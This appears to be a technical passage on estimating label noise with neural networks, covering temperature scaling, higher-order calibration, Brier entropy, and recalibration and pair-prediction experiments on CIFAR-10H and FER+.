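Gillis and Trappenberg list temperature scaling as the baseline method for calibrating a network after training. It divides the network's scores by a positive number T, the temperature, before they are converted to probabilities. Researchers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data. Raising T above 1 makes predictions less confident, and lowering it below 1 makes them more confident.

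Applying this to the members of an ensemble can change the estimated noise without changing the forecast. The table shows the effect on the two contradictory networks from the first section.

| Temperature | Members' probabilities for the first label | Entropy of the mean | Mean member entropy | Disagreement term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.988 and 0.012 | 1 bit | 0.095 bits | 0.905 bits |
| 1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |
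| 2 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1 bit | 0.811 bits | 0.189 bits |

If we fit a separate temperature for each member, we can say what happens to the average. Let zₖ be the score for label k and b = 1/T. In nats, the log loss for an observed label y and the entropy of the prediction are

log loss = ln Σₖ exp(b zₖ) − b z_y

entropy = ln Σₖ exp(b zₖ) − b Σₖ pₖ zₖ

At the best finite temperature, the derivative of the average loss with respect to b is zero. The average of z_y then equals the average of Σₖ pₖ zₖ, so the average loss on the held-out data equals the average entropy. Mean member entropy, averaged over those inputs, therefore equals the members' average log loss. Apart from sampling error, it cannot understate the average noise, even if the members remain imperfectly calibrated.

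This result doesn't hold if we fit one shared temperature to the ensemble's average prediction. Averaging makes predictions less confident, so the shared temperature and the resulting member entropies tend to be lower than if we fit a temperature to each member separately. If we scale the average itself rather than the members, the member entropies don't change. With two labels, scaling also never changes how a single member ranks inputs by entropy, so it cannot correct a member that gives a clear scan higher entropy than an ambiguous one.

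### Higher-order calibration

Ahdritz and colleagues define a stronger property for models that predict beliefs. A predictor is higher-order calibrated if, among all inputs to which it assigns the same belief Q, the true label distributions follow Q exactly. Q must put all its weight on 50% for the ambiguous X-rays, and half on 0% and half on 100% for the clear ones.

The guarantee for the noise follows directly. The expected entropy averages H over the candidates in Q, and these have the same distribution as the true label distributions in the group. Therefore

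E(H(θ)) = average of H(θ*) over all inputs given the belief Q

The expected entropy is correctly 1 bit for the ambiguous scans and 0 bits for the clear ones. By the same argument, the disagreement term equals the average divergence of the true distributions from their group mean, which is the information lost in the average prediction.

A predictor can estimate average noise correctly without being higher-order calibrated. For example, if every image has one clear label and the predictor is always certain of a wrong one, its noise estimate of 0 bits is correct. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that a predictor is higher-order calibrated exactly when its beliefs give the correct group average for every concave function of the label distribution, not only entropy.

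The guarantee applies to groups of inputs, not to single inputs. For a group of nine two-headed coins and one fair coin, a higher-order calibrated predictor gives an expected entropy of 0.1 bits. This is the correct average, but each two-headed coin has an entropy of 0 bits and the fair coin has 1 bit. A predictor that ignored its input and gave every image the same belief, matched to the whole dataset, would also be higher-order calibrated, but it would be useless for finding ambiguous images.

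On the best-guess reading, the expected entropy has the smallest expected squared error if we accept the learner's belief. Higher-order calibration makes this a fact about frequencies, because the true distribution of an input drawn at random from the group follows Q. The expected entropy under Q therefore has the smallest mean squared error of any single number used for the whole group. This is like the mint example in which the coins' biases are known to be evenly spread, where Wimmer and colleagues accept that averaging makes sense. The Bayesian reading can also use what a learner knows about one particular scan, and it needs no repeated labels, but it gives no guarantee if the belief is wrong.

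A higher-order calibrated belief also gives a range for the true noise. If a set of distributions has 90% of the weight under Q, it contains the true distribution for 90% of the inputs in the group, so the true noise lies between the set's lowest and highest entropies for at least 90% of them. Both guarantees assume that new inputs come from the same population. If a hospital begins to receive more clear scans, the average noise in a group can change while the predicted belief stays the same.

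### What k labels can determine

We never observe a true label distribution, only labels drawn from it. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore define a version of higher-order calibration that we can check with k independent labels per input. For each input, they compute how often each class appears among the k labels. Within each group of inputs, the predicted distribution of these frequencies must match the real one. With k = 1 this is ordinary calibration, and as k grows it approaches higher-order calibration.

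To measure the remaining gap, pair each true distribution with the frequencies of k labels drawn from it. The observed frequency of any label has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√k). Adding up the K labels, the average total difference between frequencies and true probabilities is at most

K/(2√k)

For ten labels and k = 50, the bound is 0.71, and the largest possible difference is 2. A slightly more careful version of the same argument gives √((K − 1)/k), or 0.42.

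If we use the observed frequencies as the belief, its expected entropy is an average of plug-in estimates, which are too low. For the ambiguous X-rays, two labels per scan give 0.5 bits instead of 1. A different measure of noise avoids this error. The Brier entropy of a distribution over two labels, scaled so that a fair coin scores 1, is

B(θ) = 4θ₁(1 − θ₁)

Two independent labels differ with probability 2θ₁(1 − θ₁), so the average Brier entropy of a group is twice its share of mixed pairs. This average is 1 for the ambiguous X-rays and 0 for the clear ones. With more than two possible labels, the unscaled version, 1 − Σₖ θₖ², is the probability that two independent labels differ.

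Two labels per input cannot determine the average Shannon entropy exactly, because they determine only the average of θ₁ and the average of its square. Both averages are the same for the two groups of coins in the next table.

| Group of coins | Share of mixed pairs | Average Brier entropy | Average Shannon entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half land heads 10% of the time, half 90% | 18% | 0.36 | 0.469 bits |
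| 32% always heads, 32% always tails, 36% fair | 18% | 0.36 | 0.360 bits |

A third toss of each coin would not help tell the groups apart either, because both groups are symmetric between heads and tails. With four tosses, all the results match for 65.6% of the coins in the first group and 68.5% in the second.

Two labels per input still confine the average Shannon entropy to a narrow range, and so give a lower bound on noise, which single labels cannot do. For a distribution over two classes with Brier entropy B, the Shannon entropy in bits lies between B and B^0.721. The same limits hold for averages over a group, and the two limits are never more than 0.12 bits apart. For example, an average Brier entropy of 0.36 means an average Shannon entropy between 0.36 and 0.479 bits.

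Ahdritz and colleagues estimate Shannon entropy more exactly by approximating it with a polynomial. If the polynomial's degree is at most k, they can calculate its average from k labels per input. To keep the error to at most ε, their proof uses a k that grows roughly as (1/ε)^1.39 and a number of examples that grows exponentially with k. They recommend Brier entropy for most practical purposes.

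Their general theorem requires about 74,000 pairs of labels per group to estimate the average Brier entropy within 0.1 at 95% confidence. If we instead count the pairs whose two labels differ, about 740 independent pairs are enough, by Hoeffding's inequality.

### Recalibrating a trained network

Ahdritz and colleagues also describe a way to turn an ordinary network into one that predicts beliefs:

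1. Train the network as usual, with one label per input.
2. Group inputs that receive similar predictions, such as probabilities between 0.60 and 0.65.
3. Collect k independent labels for each of many new inputs in every group.
4. Convert each set of k labels into a list of frequencies.
5. Replace the network's prediction for the group with the collection of these lists, giving each the same weight.
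6. For a new input, find its group and average the entropies of the lists.

With two labels there are only k + 1 possible lists, but with ten labels there are 55 for k = 2 and 92,378 for k = 10. As k grows, the theoretical guarantee for ten labels therefore requires far more data than anyone is likely to collect, although the method may work well with less.

They tested the procedure on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs with at least 50 human labels each. They sorted the photographs into 100 groups by most probable class and ten levels of confidence, then used half the photographs for recalibration and half for testing. They also tested it on FER+, which has about 36,000 pictures of faces, each with ten judgements of the emotion shown. There they also tried training a network to predict the frequencies of k labels directly. The table gives the average absolute difference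 between the estimated noise and the average noise of the group.

| Labels per image | CIFAR-10H, recalibrated | FER+, recalibrated | FER+, trained on k labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.501 | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.349 | 0.418 |
| 3 | – | 0.217 | 0.369 |
| 4 | – | 0.139 | 0.355 |
| 5 | 0.158 | – | – |
| 10 | 0.088 | 0.041 | – |
| 50 | 0.026 | – | – |

An ordinary ensemble of eight networks had an error of 0.308 on CIFAR-10H, about the same as recalibration with two labels and more than three times that of recalibration with ten. This is a direct test of mean member entropy, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the ensemble learned from CIFAR-10's original labels, whereas recalibration used answers from the same annotators who supplied the reference. The published figure doesn't show whether the ensemble's estimates were too high or too low.

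The CIFAR-10H errors for one and two labels are puzzlingly large. They are well above the dataset's average noise, which Ahdritz and colleagues give as 0.17, but a plug-in estimate lies, on average, between 0 and the true noise, so its error should not exceed the noise. The published errors may be averages that count every group equally, which would give the rare ambiguous photographs much more influence.

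The small errors in the bottom rows are measured against a reference noise that is itself a plug-in estimate, from about 50 answers on CIFAR-10H and ten on FER+. When recalibration uses the same number of labels, the recalibrated estimate and the reference are too low by a similar amount, so comparing them hides the error. Each estimate is also compared only with a group average, so the results don't measure how well the method separates noisy from clear photographs within a group.

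### Predicting pairs of labels

Johnson and colleagues introduced the version with two labels earlier in 2024. They train a network to predict both labels together, so that for ten classes it outputs a 10 × 10 table of probabilities. They then use the table to calculate how much seeing one label would change the prediction of the other. They call this cheating, by analogy with a student who looks at someone else's answer because they don't know it themselves. If the network has already learned the label distribution, seeing one label doesn't change its prediction of the other.

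If p(y) is the probability of label y, and p(y | y) its probability after the network has seen y once, their measure is

V(y) = p(y) × (p(y | y) − p(y))

For the ambiguous X-rays, if one doctor says "cast", the probability that a second doctor says it too stays at 50%, so V = 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. For the clear X-rays, that probability rises to 100%, so V = 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the network is calibrated for pairs, V(y) equals the variance of the true probability of y among the inputs that the network cannot tell apart. When there are two possible labels, the average Brier entropy in such a group is therefore 4p(1 − p) − 4V, which is again 1 for the ambiguous X-rays and 0 for the clear ones.

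The variance also limits the error for most inputs. If V is at most 0.0005 among inputs with a prediction of 50%, at least 95% of them have a true probability within √(0.0005/0.05) = 0.1 of the prediction, and therefore noise of at least 0.971 bits.

In an experiment on CIFAR-10H, the networks trained first on another set of human labels and then on half of the CIFAR-10H photographs. A harder version added classes and scrambled the centre of each image. The table compares the predicted variance with the actual squared error of the probabilities, each summed over the classes. SNGP is a network design that accounts for distance from the training data.

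| Method | Original task, predicted | Original task, actual | Harder task, predicted | Harder task, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pair prediction | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction with SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error almost tripled on the harder task, while the variance between its members stayed the same. Its average prediction was fairly well calibrated on both tasks, so an ordinary calibration check did not reveal the problem.

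We can also use these figures to check the ensemble's noise estimate if we measure noise by the unscaled Brier entropy. For a calibrated average prediction, total uncertainty equals the true noise plus the actual squared error. The ensemble splits the same total into mean member entropy and the variance between members. Mean member entropy must therefore exceed the true noise by the actual squared error minus that variance, a difference of 0.039 on the original task and 0.134 on the harder one. The calibration errors that Johnson and colleagues report could change either figure by about 0.06, so the estimate was clearly too high on the harder task, but we cannot be sure about the original one. These networks learned from the annotators' own labels, so a mismatch between two kinds of label does not explain the excess.

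Pairs of labels can also be used to correct an existing ensemble. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) do this for two classes in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*. They first add a little random noise to the ensemble's mean and variance, because otherwise the error in measuring calibration may not shrink as data accumulate. For each combination of mean and variance, they then estimate how often the first label is 1 and how often both labels are 1. They use these two frequencies to calculate a corrected mean and variance. With n pairs, the remaining calibration error shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor, without assumptions about the true label distributions.

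### Outcomes that happen only once

All these methods need independent labels for the same input. These are easy to get when a small model is trained to imitate a large one, since the large model can generate many labels for each input. When people provide the labels, asking one doctor twice may only show that the doctor is consistent, so the second label should come from another doctor chosen at random.

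A patient's outcome cannot be repeated. Ahdritz and colleagues consider this limitation inherent to the problem. A second opinion on the scan doesn't help, because it is a different label from the outcome.

We can get repeated outcomes by giving the model less information. If the input is only a patient's age group, sex and smoking status, many patients share it, and their outcomes are repeated labels for that input. But these labels measure the noise given only those three facts. Adding the scan to the input lowers the average noise or leaves it the same, so the result is only an upper bound on the average noise with the scan included, as the held-out log loss is. A useful lower bound on the noise given the exact scan requires an assumption, such as that patients with similar scans have similar risks.
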